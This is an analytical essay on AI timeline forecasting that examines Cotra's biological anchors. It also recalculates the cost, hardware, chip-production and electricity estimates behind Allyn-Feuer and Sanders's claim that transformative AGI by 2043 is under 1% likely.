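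Complexity may still be useful in its own right. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) varies the number of units in a network and the complexity of each unit separately. Increasing either one improves performance, and for a fixed number of parameters the best networks balance the two. This gives Allyn-Feuer and Sanders some support, since extra complexity inside a unit can be worth the parameters it uses. But adding simpler units also helps, so AI may not need to copy the brain's balance.

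A faithful imitation of the brain might require 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but that range is too high as a central estimate of the computing needed to match what the brain can do.

### From the brain to a date

Cotra's report goes beyond estimating the brain's computing, because a system also has to be trained. She estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating computing as the main bottleneck to AI progress, which makes the vague question of when AI will arrive measurable.

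Ajeya Cotra's lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor, assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest estimate, the evolution anchor, adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The neural-network anchors lie between these and carry most of the weight. They assume a system that runs at roughly the brain's speed but learns as inefficiently as the networks of 2020:

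training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the system × number of examples × seconds per example

Larger networks need more training examples. The computation required also depends on the length of each example, which is how long the system must act before it can tell whether it did well. For a system that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ examples, training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts a second, about 4 × 10³⁴ if it lasts an hour and 3 × 10³⁸ if it lasts a year.

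| Anchor | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of months or years | 15% |
| Genome: a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| More computing than any of these | 10% |

Cotra used three trends to estimate when the computing requirement would be met. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP.

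By 2050 that limit would be about $400 billion. Computing would be about 4,000 times cheaper than in 2020, when a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and algorithms would be perhaps 1,000 times more efficient. The largest training run would then be equivalent to about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. This would cover the lifetime anchor and much of the range for the first two neural-network anchors. The three anchors together have 55% of the weight, so this rough version of the calculation gives a median near 2050.

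The weights given to the anchors are a matter of judgment. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. If two anchors are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning favours a figure between them, closer to the more precise one. If they are rival theories and only one can be right, it makes more sense to keep both and give each a probability, as Cotra does. This leaves a very wide range, but Karnofsky still found her forecast of transformative AI the most informative one.

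In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. She had lowered her bar to AI that could automate research, which would then bring about the other changes expected of transformative AI, and she thought training on short examples might be enough to reach it. Deep learning had also kept improving as models grew, with no sign of a major obstacle. Later forecasting models based on hers add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

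### Two routes to the cost of training

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the computing needed for training in two ways. They think Cotra is too pessimistic about how much data AGI needs, because people learn their jobs in a single lifetime. Evolution prepared the brain for this, but only through a genome of a few billion bits, which they consider too small to hold much learned information. This argument is not conclusive, because finding a short program can take a very long search. Erdil's estimate of the search for better algorithms relies on that possibility.

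Their first method uses the lifetime anchor with their own estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the upper end of their range, thirty years of learning takes about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is the total they quote. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would take about 10²⁹.

The second estimate starts from a plan by the chip company Cerebras to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say this would take 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the inputs they list, 1,000 machines each running at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year, give about a fifth of that. They multiply by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons and by 10 because Cerebras assumed that most connections could be left out. They also multiply by 10,000 for data, because about a million nerve fibres each carry 100 bits a second into the brain. That makes 5 × 10¹⁶ bits in 30 years, 10,000 times the amount of text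 used to train GPT-3. The result is 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which they consider the more realistic of their two estimates.

The data factor makes this route hard to accept. The Cerebras plan runs the whole network once for every 16 bits of text. At that rate, processing 100 million bits of sensory data a second would mean running the entire brain about six million times a second, though its neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second. Limiting the network to a hundred runs a second would reduce the total to about 10³⁰ FLOP, the same as the first route. The amount of sensory data is also a poor guide to what learning requires, since people born blind receive far less and still learn most kinds of work.

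Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that training would cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion at 2023 prices. If computing became 100,000 times cheaper, the cost would fall to between $7 million and $700 billion, which they consider affordable when spread over billions of hours of work.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that training would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, which is no higher than the range in which Cotra puts most of her probability. The training requirement therefore can't explain why the paper gives only a 0.4% chance by 2043 while Cotra's median is 2050. The difference comes more from the computing needed to run the system, the paper's higher bar for what counts as transformative, and the other steps in its calculation.

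### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects brain anchors. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he argues that the brain's computing is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than its power consumption of about 20 watts. He expects engineers to build AGI in a way that differs from the brain, and thinks the computing required will depend on what they know by then. He also notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec used a brain anchor in 1988 to predict machines with human-level computing power by about 2010. Computers reached the level Moravec estimated, but human-level AI did not follow.

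This does not support the sceptics' case. If the brain's computing has no bearing on what AI needs, a high estimate of it is no reason to expect a long wait. Yudkowsky himself suspected that a forecast of 2050 was too late.

Cotra's model addresses part of the objection by letting better algorithms reduce the computing requirement and by spreading its probability over many orders of magnitude. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but uses it only to set limits on when transformative AI is likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare brains and AI to birds and planes, and allow for AGI that needs 10,000 times more or less computing than the brain. They still regard the brain as the best starting point available.

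Karnofsky's reply supports an upper limit on the computing needed better than it supports a lower one. If some amount of computing is enough to do what the brain does, computing stops being an obstacle once that much is affordable. A sceptic who gives AGI a very low probability by 2043 needs evidence of a minimum, which brain anchors don't provide.

### Comparison with actual models

Leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. The largest published estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

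| Training requirement | FLOP | Compared with 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| Lifetime anchor, brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |
| Neural network, one-second examples | 10³¹ | 20,000 times more |
| Neural network, one-hour examples | 4 × 10³⁴ | About 70 million times more |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's second route | 8 × 10³⁴ | 160 million times more |
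| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times more |

Developers have therefore passed the lowest anchor by a factor of 500 without producing AGI. Either the brain does much more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or current algorithms learn much less efficiently than the brain. Erdil takes the second view, and Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5% because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.

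The higher anchors have been no better as guides to when useful abilities appear. For example, if the model behind METR's May 2026 result on software tasks was trained with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used about one two-thousandth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower training estimate.

This shows that a great deal of valuable work needs much less training than the higher anchors imply. It doesn't refute those anchors, because they describe systems that can do far more than write software. The largest training run could also reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about five and a half years if it grew fourfold each year, though developers would need to find the money, chips and electricity.

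The gap is even larger for running a model. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with a trillion active parameters producing 100 tokens a second, faster than anyone can write, would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is at least 500,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain. Such a model still can't do every office job, let alone control a robot as well as a person controls a body, and the abilities it lacks may take much more computing. But for the work models can already do, the brain figure greatly overstates the computing required.

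## From computing needed to cost per hour

To convert computing into an hourly cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. They assume that it performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and would rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale, a discount from the cheapest cloud price they found, $4.76. A dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an hour, so a system that needs as much computing as their estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

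Running costs would have to fall by five orders of magnitude, from $2.5 million to $25 an hour. Some of the fall could come from cheaper chips and electricity, and some from an AGI that needs less computing than the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign probabilities to different amounts of each and estimate a 16% chance that running costs will fall below $25 an hour by 2043.

### Where the 16% comes from

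"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" treats the amount of computing AGI will need as an entirely open question. The first AGI might need far more than a brain, since engineers still struggle to match muscles and photosynthesis, which evolution has refined for a very long time. It might also need far less, since a few thousand transistors can do arithmetic that takes a person billions of neurons, and an AI that answers phones doesn't need a sense of smell. The paper therefore assigns a 10% probability to each of ten bins, one for each order of magnitude from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more.

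They are more confident about hardware. They give a 2% chance that computing per dollar does not improve, a 50% chance that it improves tenfold, 40% a hundredfold, 6% a thousandfold, and 2% ten-thousandfold or more. The table shows what an hour of AGI would cost in each case.

| FLOP/s needed (10% per bin) | No gain (2%) | 10 times (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times (2%) | Chance of under $25 | Chance of exactly $25 |
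|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | under $0.01 | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁵ (five bins) | $2.5 million or more | $250,000 or more | $25,000 or more | $2,500 or more | $250 or more | 0% | 0% |
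| **Total** | | | | | | **15.6%** | **10.0%** |

The probability of each combination is 10% times the figure at the top of its column. For example, the chance that AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less and that hardware improves tenfold is 5%. The probabilities of all the combinations that cost less than $25 add up to 15.6%, which the co-authors round to 16%.

### How easily it changes

Five of the combinations cost exactly $25, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count them all as failures. Their published table rounds costs to one digit, so four of these combinations appear as $30 and look less close than they are. It gives no figure for the fifth, in which AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less and hardware does not improve. Counting them as successes raises the chance from 15.6% to 25.6%. (They did not publish this figure or the variations below, which are new calculations from their inputs.)

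Their description of the result fits the higher number, 25.6%. They call the 16% the chance that costs fall by five orders of magnitude or more, and a fall from $2.5 million to $25 is exactly five. They also put the chance of AGI needing at most a thousandth of the brain's computing at about 30%, and at most a ten-thousandth at about 20%. Continuing that pattern through the other bins also gives 25.6%.

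Still, one reason to be strict is that the $25 also has to pay for training and, in many jobs, a robot. As a compromise, treating each bin as a range puts half of the borderline probability below $25, which gives about 21%.

The five highest bins matter more because they hold half of the probability and success is impossible in them. Even if hardware improved ten-thousandfold, a system that needed 10²¹ FLOP/s would still cost $250 an hour. Removing those bins and giving the other five 20% each doubles the result to 31%, or raises it to 51% if $25 an hour counts as a success.

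Whether to remove the high bins depends partly on what the first of the ten steps means. Sanders described it as the invention of algorithms that work with realistic amounts of computing. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, one AGI would need ten billion H100s, which is unrealistic. At 10²¹ it would need a million, or two-thirds of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the first step has already succeeded in Sanders's sense, at least some of the high bins should be removed. Removing all five would limit AGI's needs to at most 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is probably too low for anyone who accepts the co-authors' brain estimate.

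| Change to the inputs | Chance of running costs low enough | Transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Count $25 as a success | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| Make every hardware outcome ten times better | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| Remove the five highest bins | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Make every computing requirement a thousand times lower | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| Remove the five highest bins and count $25 as a success | 51.2% | 1.3% |

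The last column keeps the other nine steps fixed. This understates the effect of lower computing requirements, because an AGI that needs less computing also needs fewer chips and less power.

Since every bin has the same probability, each factor of ten adds about ten percentage points, whether it comes from better hardware, a lower brain estimate or a higher price ceiling. The brain estimate is by far the least certain. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, so on that estimate this step had already succeeded before Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper. They call their distribution extremely optimistic because it gives a 20% chance that AGI needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computing, but that is a thousandth of their own high estimate. Christiano pointed out that the distribution also has to allow for better algorithms, and he thought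 thousandfold improvements over twenty years were common in software.

### The case for slow progress in hardware

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their hardware forecast on the improvement from the A100 to the H100, its successor, which came out about three years later. Computing per dollar rose 2.1-fold, or about 27% a year, which is close to the trend for graphics chips from 2006 to 2021. They allow fifteen years for further improvement and the last five for building enough chips. Fifteen years at the same pace would make computing about 38 times cheaper, which is less than two of the five orders of magnitude.

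They expect even that pace to be hard to sustain. The H100 system performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second as the A100 system, and they divide the gain into three parts:

- **Density.** It has about 50% more transistors. Chipmakers expected slower growth from here: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC forecast gains of 30% and then a little over 10% for its next two generations, after gains of 74% to 88% in earlier ones.
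- **Clock speed.** It runs about 40% faster. The previous generation had been slower than the one before it, and heat has kept most chips between 1 and 5 GHz since the mid-2000s.
- **Design.** Each transistor does about 50% more in each clock cycle. The co-authors see the most room for improvement here, because the H100 still uses about 80,000 transistors for every operation it performs per cycle. But Google's specialised AI chip was about as efficient as the A100, which suggests that designers had already found most of the easy savings.

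The price per transistor did not fall between the two systems. If design alone kept improving by 50% every three years, it would contribute roughly a factor of seven over the fifteen years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider electricity an even harder problem than the cost of making chips. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs $0.10 an hour. A system that performs 10²¹ FLOP/s needs a million of them, so its electricity alone costs $100,000 an hour. They calculate that 100 million such systems would use about as much energy as the sunlight reaching the Earth. At that scale, they argue, even free electricity from nuclear fusion would not help, because the waste heat would overheat the planet.

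More efficient transistors can't close this gap either. At room temperature, reducing the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold takes a change of at least 60 millivolts, so making the current 10,000 times smaller when the transistor is off than when it is on takes at least 240 millivolts. Lowering the voltage saves energy, but below a certain point the transistors leak too much current. The co-authors put the chance of cutting the transistor's energy use by five orders of magnitude well below 1%.

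This is a good argument against running a brain-sized AGI at 10²¹ FLOP/s, but it does little to rule out the smaller gains in their forecast. If chips became free and used as much electricity per operation as the H100, the cost of computing would fall 25-fold, from $2.50 to $0.10. Operations per watt rose 1.8-fold between the A100 and H100 systems. Five more steps of that size would raise them about 19-fold, enough for computing to become a hundred times cheaper.

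Some new technology could avoid the 60-millivolt limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 20% chance that someone will invent a better device than the transistor that can be mass-produced by about 2035. If that happens, they give a 5% chance that it will be more than ten times better, and then a 30% chance that manufacturers can produce it at scale in time, for a combined chance of 0.3%. They also list six major improvements to transistors and their manufacture, which took between 12 and 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production. Any replacement that will matter by 2043 should therefore already exist in a laboratory, and investors have shown little confidence in the candidates so far.

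They conclude that if AGI at human cost exists by 2043, it will almost certainly be because it needs far less computing than a brain. So even if the hardware argument is entirely right, it leaves open most of the question of whether such AGI will exist by then.

### Chips since 2023

Hardware has improved faster than the 27% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. Epoch AI finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Over three years that is a 3.3-fold gain, compared with about 2-fold at 27%. If that rate continued for fifteen years, the gain would be about 400-fold, well above the hundredfold that they treat as a good outcome.

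Three years is a short time to judge this trend, especially because the gains came unevenly. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison also suggests faster progress. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, making it 37 times more cost-effective. In about nine years, cost-effectiveness therefore improved by nearly as much as the co-authors expected in fifteen.

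Prices could also fall without advances in physics. Most spending goes to Nvidia, whose high profit margins mean that its chips give less performance per dollar than some specialised ones, including Google's. More competition would bring the average price closer to the cost of production, though this saving can only happen once.

Operations per second don't fully measure how cheaply a chip runs AI, because memory and the connections between chips also matter. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

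These are real improvements on the 2023 forecast, but making every hardware outcome ten times better raises the 16% by only ten percentage points.

### What AI costs to run now

At the co-authors' 2023 price for computing, the 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that a trillion-parameter language model needs would cost $0.50 an hour. The real cost is higher because chips are idle at times while data reaches them, and because agents read long documents and make several attempts at a task. The cost per completed task is therefore a better guide than the cost per hour, and it varies enormously.

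*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. If a run costs $5,000, each attempt costs $10, the same as 24 minutes of human work at $25 an hour. Many of these problems would take a programmer longer than that, and most programmers earn more than $25 an hour. A proper comparison would also divide the cost per attempt by the model's success rate and add the cost of checking its work.

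AI compared much less favorably in late 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. That would pay for 120 hours of human work. Both examples involve models near the frontier, so they show what a new ability costs soon after it arrives.

Once a model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The central estimate for software problems was also about 5-fold, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall at all. They then adjusted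 for cheaper hardware and used only models that anyone can run, which removed most of the effect of competition. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

If better algorithms did the same for AGI, they would cut its computing needs a thousandfold in a little over six years, which is most of the three to four orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think has to come from lower computing requirements. But the trend measures how quickly developers reduce the computing needed for an existing ability, often by training a small model to imitate a large one. Nobody can do this for AGI until someone has built a version that needs more computing, so the reduction may start too late to help by 2043.

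### Evidence that costs are not falling

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Newer models are larger and reason for longer, so each new record costs more even as the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending on each run. These findings give sceptics some support, since they suggest that the first AGI could be very expensive.

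Ord takes this concern further, arguing that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, mostly helps by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. Users pay for that reasoning every time they use the model, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. Ord estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as letting a model reason for 100 times longer.

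Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the extra costs last. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold each year. It also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 unreliable, because he read it from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis.

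Epoch AI's reply is convincing for abilities that developers can transfer to smaller models. It also gives reasons the fall might slow: a model may need some minimum size to be a capable agent, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall in the posted prices of text and code models. Using benchmark scores to compare models of the same quality, Zhu estimated that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training reduces the estimate to about 30%. The quality-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, but this period is too short to show that the decline has ended.

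Part of the difference from the 5-fold to 10-fold estimates is that Zhu covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues base their main result on the models that offered the best value. Price per token also leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but he could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the per-task result in the first version of his paper. Every model's token use had been measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Emberson and Roodman, whom he cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so he cannot use them to test it.

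Whether AGI meets the 2043 deadline could depend on which of these rates is used. Suppose the first AGI appears in 2035 and costs $25,000 an hour. The cost would reach $25 in 2038 if it fell 10-fold a year, in 2039 if it fell 5-fold a year, and in about 2048 if it fell by 40% a year.

As frontier AI takes on longer tasks, each one costs more to run, but paying a person to do it would also cost more. Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that what matters is the cost relative to a human doing the same task. If AI takes on tasks that are ten times longer and cost ten times as much to run, it is no less competitive than before.

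### From some work to all work

Today's prices cover only the work AI can already do, and transformative AGI would have to do much more. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Shortcomings like these add to the cost even when the computing is cheap. If a worker paid $25 an hour has to spend half an hour checking each hour of AI work, the checking alone costs $12.50 per hour of AI work. More computing might make the checking unnecessary, but nobody knows how much it would take. The cost of controlling a robot is just as uncertain, since the prices above are all for text, code and puzzles. For office work, though, today's prices suggest that 16% is too low.

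## Chip factories, power plants and interruptions

AI that costs less than $25 an hour will change little if there are only enough chips and electricity to run a small amount of it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46% chance that the world can expand production of both far enough by 2043. They multiply this by a 38% chance that the work stays on schedule, which is the product of five probabilities, one for each event that could interrupt it.

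### From hours of work to wafers

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate how many chips and power plants AI would need to do a tenth of the world's work, or a trillion hours a year, the same amount as in their estimate for robots. Since this step assumes AI is already cheap to run, they suppose each AI worker needs only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of their estimate for the brain. They also suppose that chips in 2038 will perform a hundred times as well as an H100 for the same price and electricity use.

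Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, each of which holds about 50 chips of this size. Each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 2 kilowatts. If AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a trillion hours of work takes about 300,000 wafers and 30 one-gigawatt power plants. If it needs 10¹⁸, the same work takes 30 million wafers and 3,000 power plants. California generates about 30 gigawatts and the United States about 500.

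Training makes the range much wider. The co-authors assume one complete training run for every billion hours of work, or 1,000 runs a year, which would need between 20,000 and a billion wafers. That many runs is hard to defend, because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. With ten runs a year, the upper figure falls to 10 million wafers.

### Seven levels of need

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide this range into seven levels, treat the levels as equally likely, and guess the odds of meeting each one. They assume chips last five years, so a need for 10 million wafers means making 2 million a year.

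| Wafers needed | Yearly growth in output needed for 15 years | Odds of enough wafers | Gigawatt plants needed | Odds of enough power | Odds of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | None | 99% | Under 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | None | 99% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 17% | 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 36% | 50% | 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 58% | 10% | 1,000 | 33% | 3% |
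| 1 billion | 85% | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 85% | 2% | Over 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last column averages 46%. It is the product of the probabilities for wafers and power, which assumes that the two are independent. If they were as positively correlated as those probabilities allow, the average would rise only to 51%.

The power figures seem to contain a mistake. A million wafers hold 50 million chips, which at 2 kilowatts each draw 100 gigawatts, but the table lists 10. The same error appears in the text of the paper, which gives 10,000 power plants for the largest training needs where the calculation behind it gives 100,000. Matching each number of wafers with the right amount of power lowers the average from 46% to about 38%. (This figure and the other corrections below are new calculations from the co-authors' inputs.)

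The even spread across the seven levels is a mistake in the other direction, because it gives a three-in-seven chance to levels that contradict the cost step. That step limits AI to $25 an hour, including training. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 100 million wafers' worth would cost about $110 trillion a year, or $110 for each of the trillion hours of work. A billion wafers' worth would cost about $1,100 for each hour of work.

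Without those three levels, the average rises to 79%, or 67% with the power figures corrected. Even 67% is probably too high, because in most cases where the cost step succeeds, AI costs about $2.50 an hour, which implies about 3 million wafers and 300 gigawatts just to run it. Weighting the needs by how often the cost step produces them gives a little over 50%. So the co-authors count some of the difficulty twice, but the mistake in the power figures hides most of the effect. With both corrected, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is still about 0.5% or 0.6%.

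### Chip production since 2023

In early 2023 Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $16 billion a year, having grown by about 50% a year since 2018. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that if this growth continued until 2042, revenue would reach $36 trillion a year and Nvidia would need about 50 million wafers a year, 25 times the world's output of the most advanced chips in 2022.

Growth since then has been far faster. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That is about $430 billion a year, or 27 times the 2023 figure. At 50% annual growth, revenue would have reached that level in 2031.

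Revenue is a poor measure of production because Nvidia can raise its prices and also sells networking equipment. The number of wafers has grown much more slowly. TSMC could be making 180,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometre process by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), and nearly 100,000 a month with its 2-nanometre process by the end of the year. Together these come to about 3.4 million a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the world's output of 5-nanometre wafers, the most advanced at the time, at about 2 million in 2022. If all the older production lines are still running, total output has risen about 2.7-fold in four years, or 28% a year.

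AI chips have gained much more than this because they have taken capacity from other products. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. At 180,000 wafers a month, 60% is well over a million wafers a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used about 20,000 a year in early 2023. The increase is more than fiftyfold, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because the newer one includes other companies' AI chips.

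This changes the middle of their table. If a million wafers are needed, the industry must make 200,000 a year. It already makes several times that many, so their 90% estimate should be close to 100%. If 10 million are needed, it must make 2 million a year. Production for AI is already more than half that, with twelve years left until 2038, so their 50% estimate is much too low.

The next level, 100 million wafers, is harder to judge. It would require making 20 million a year. To reach that rate by 2038, TSMC would have to increase output from its two newest processes by about 16% a year, and all of that output would have to go to AI. The co-authors expected AI to grow at first by taking capacity from phones and laptops, but little of that capacity will be left to take once AI has 86% of the production lines. Further growth will then require new factories, which take three to five years to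 build.

TSMC is expanding faster than 16% a year. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that the company is doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity and planned to start up five 2-nanometre factories in 2026. Wccftech's *TSMC Doubles Down on 2nm With Five Fabs Ramping at Once* adds that it plans nine new factories or conversions each year. A Borecraft blog post, *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, says its newest capacity will grow 70% a year through 2028, though a new process always grows quickly from a small start. The 10% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give to 100 million wafers now looks pessimistic, but two or three years of rapid building are weak evidence about the next twelve years.

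### Machines and memory

The supply of machines that print the finest patterns on wafers limits chip production, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $200 million and can process about 60,000 advanced wafers a year, since every wafer passes through around 20 times. Making 20 million wafers a year would take about 340 machines. ASML expected to build about 60 in 2023, and at that pace it could supply them in under six years. The next level up, 200 million wafers a year, would take more than 3,000 machines and over half a century. The limit therefore matters mostly for needs that the cost step has already ruled out.

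Memory could be a more immediate problem. The co-authors count only the wafers for processors, but AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which factories make on separate wafers. According to The Decoder, this memory takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest version takes even more. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and that the company attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

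The size of these contracts weakens another of the co-authors' arguments. They doubted that investors would invest $100 billion or $1 trillion in computing before they could be sure AGI would be profitable. Nvidia has now promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars without that certainty, because existing AI sells well enough.

Money does not remove the delays, however. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of the chip shortage that began in 2020. Carmakers lost about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue to it in 2021 alone, yet chipmakers still had not caught up three years after it started. AI companies now face a similar shortage, and SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for 3-nanometre chips for at least two more years. But the car industry needed a modest increase in old kinds of chips, while today's shortage comes after a huge increase in the newest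 ones. Today's shortage shows that demand has grown faster than supply, but supply may still be growing very fast.

### Electricity

Even if the supply of wafers were certain at every level, the co-authors' odds of having enough power would limit the probability of this step to 57%. Correcting the power figures makes electricity an even tighter limit, because the chips from 10 million wafers would draw 1,000 gigawatts, twice what the United States generates.

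Nuclear plants take about a decade from planning to connection, plants that burn fuel take about four years to build, and solar and wind farms take about two. Money is also an obstacle, since 100 gigawatts would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at $1 to $10 per watt. AI would also have to compete for electricity with cars, heating and industry, which would need thousands of gigawatts of new supply to stop burning fossil fuels.

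Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves describe a more hopeful case. In 2023 the world was installing enough solar panels each year to supply about 30 gigawatts on average, and installations were growing by more than 20% a year. If growth continued at 20%, the panels installed from 2023 to 2038 would supply about 2,600 gigawatts. Supplying AI with 1,000 gigawatts would take well over a third of that, and data centres would need batteries or other power plants at night.

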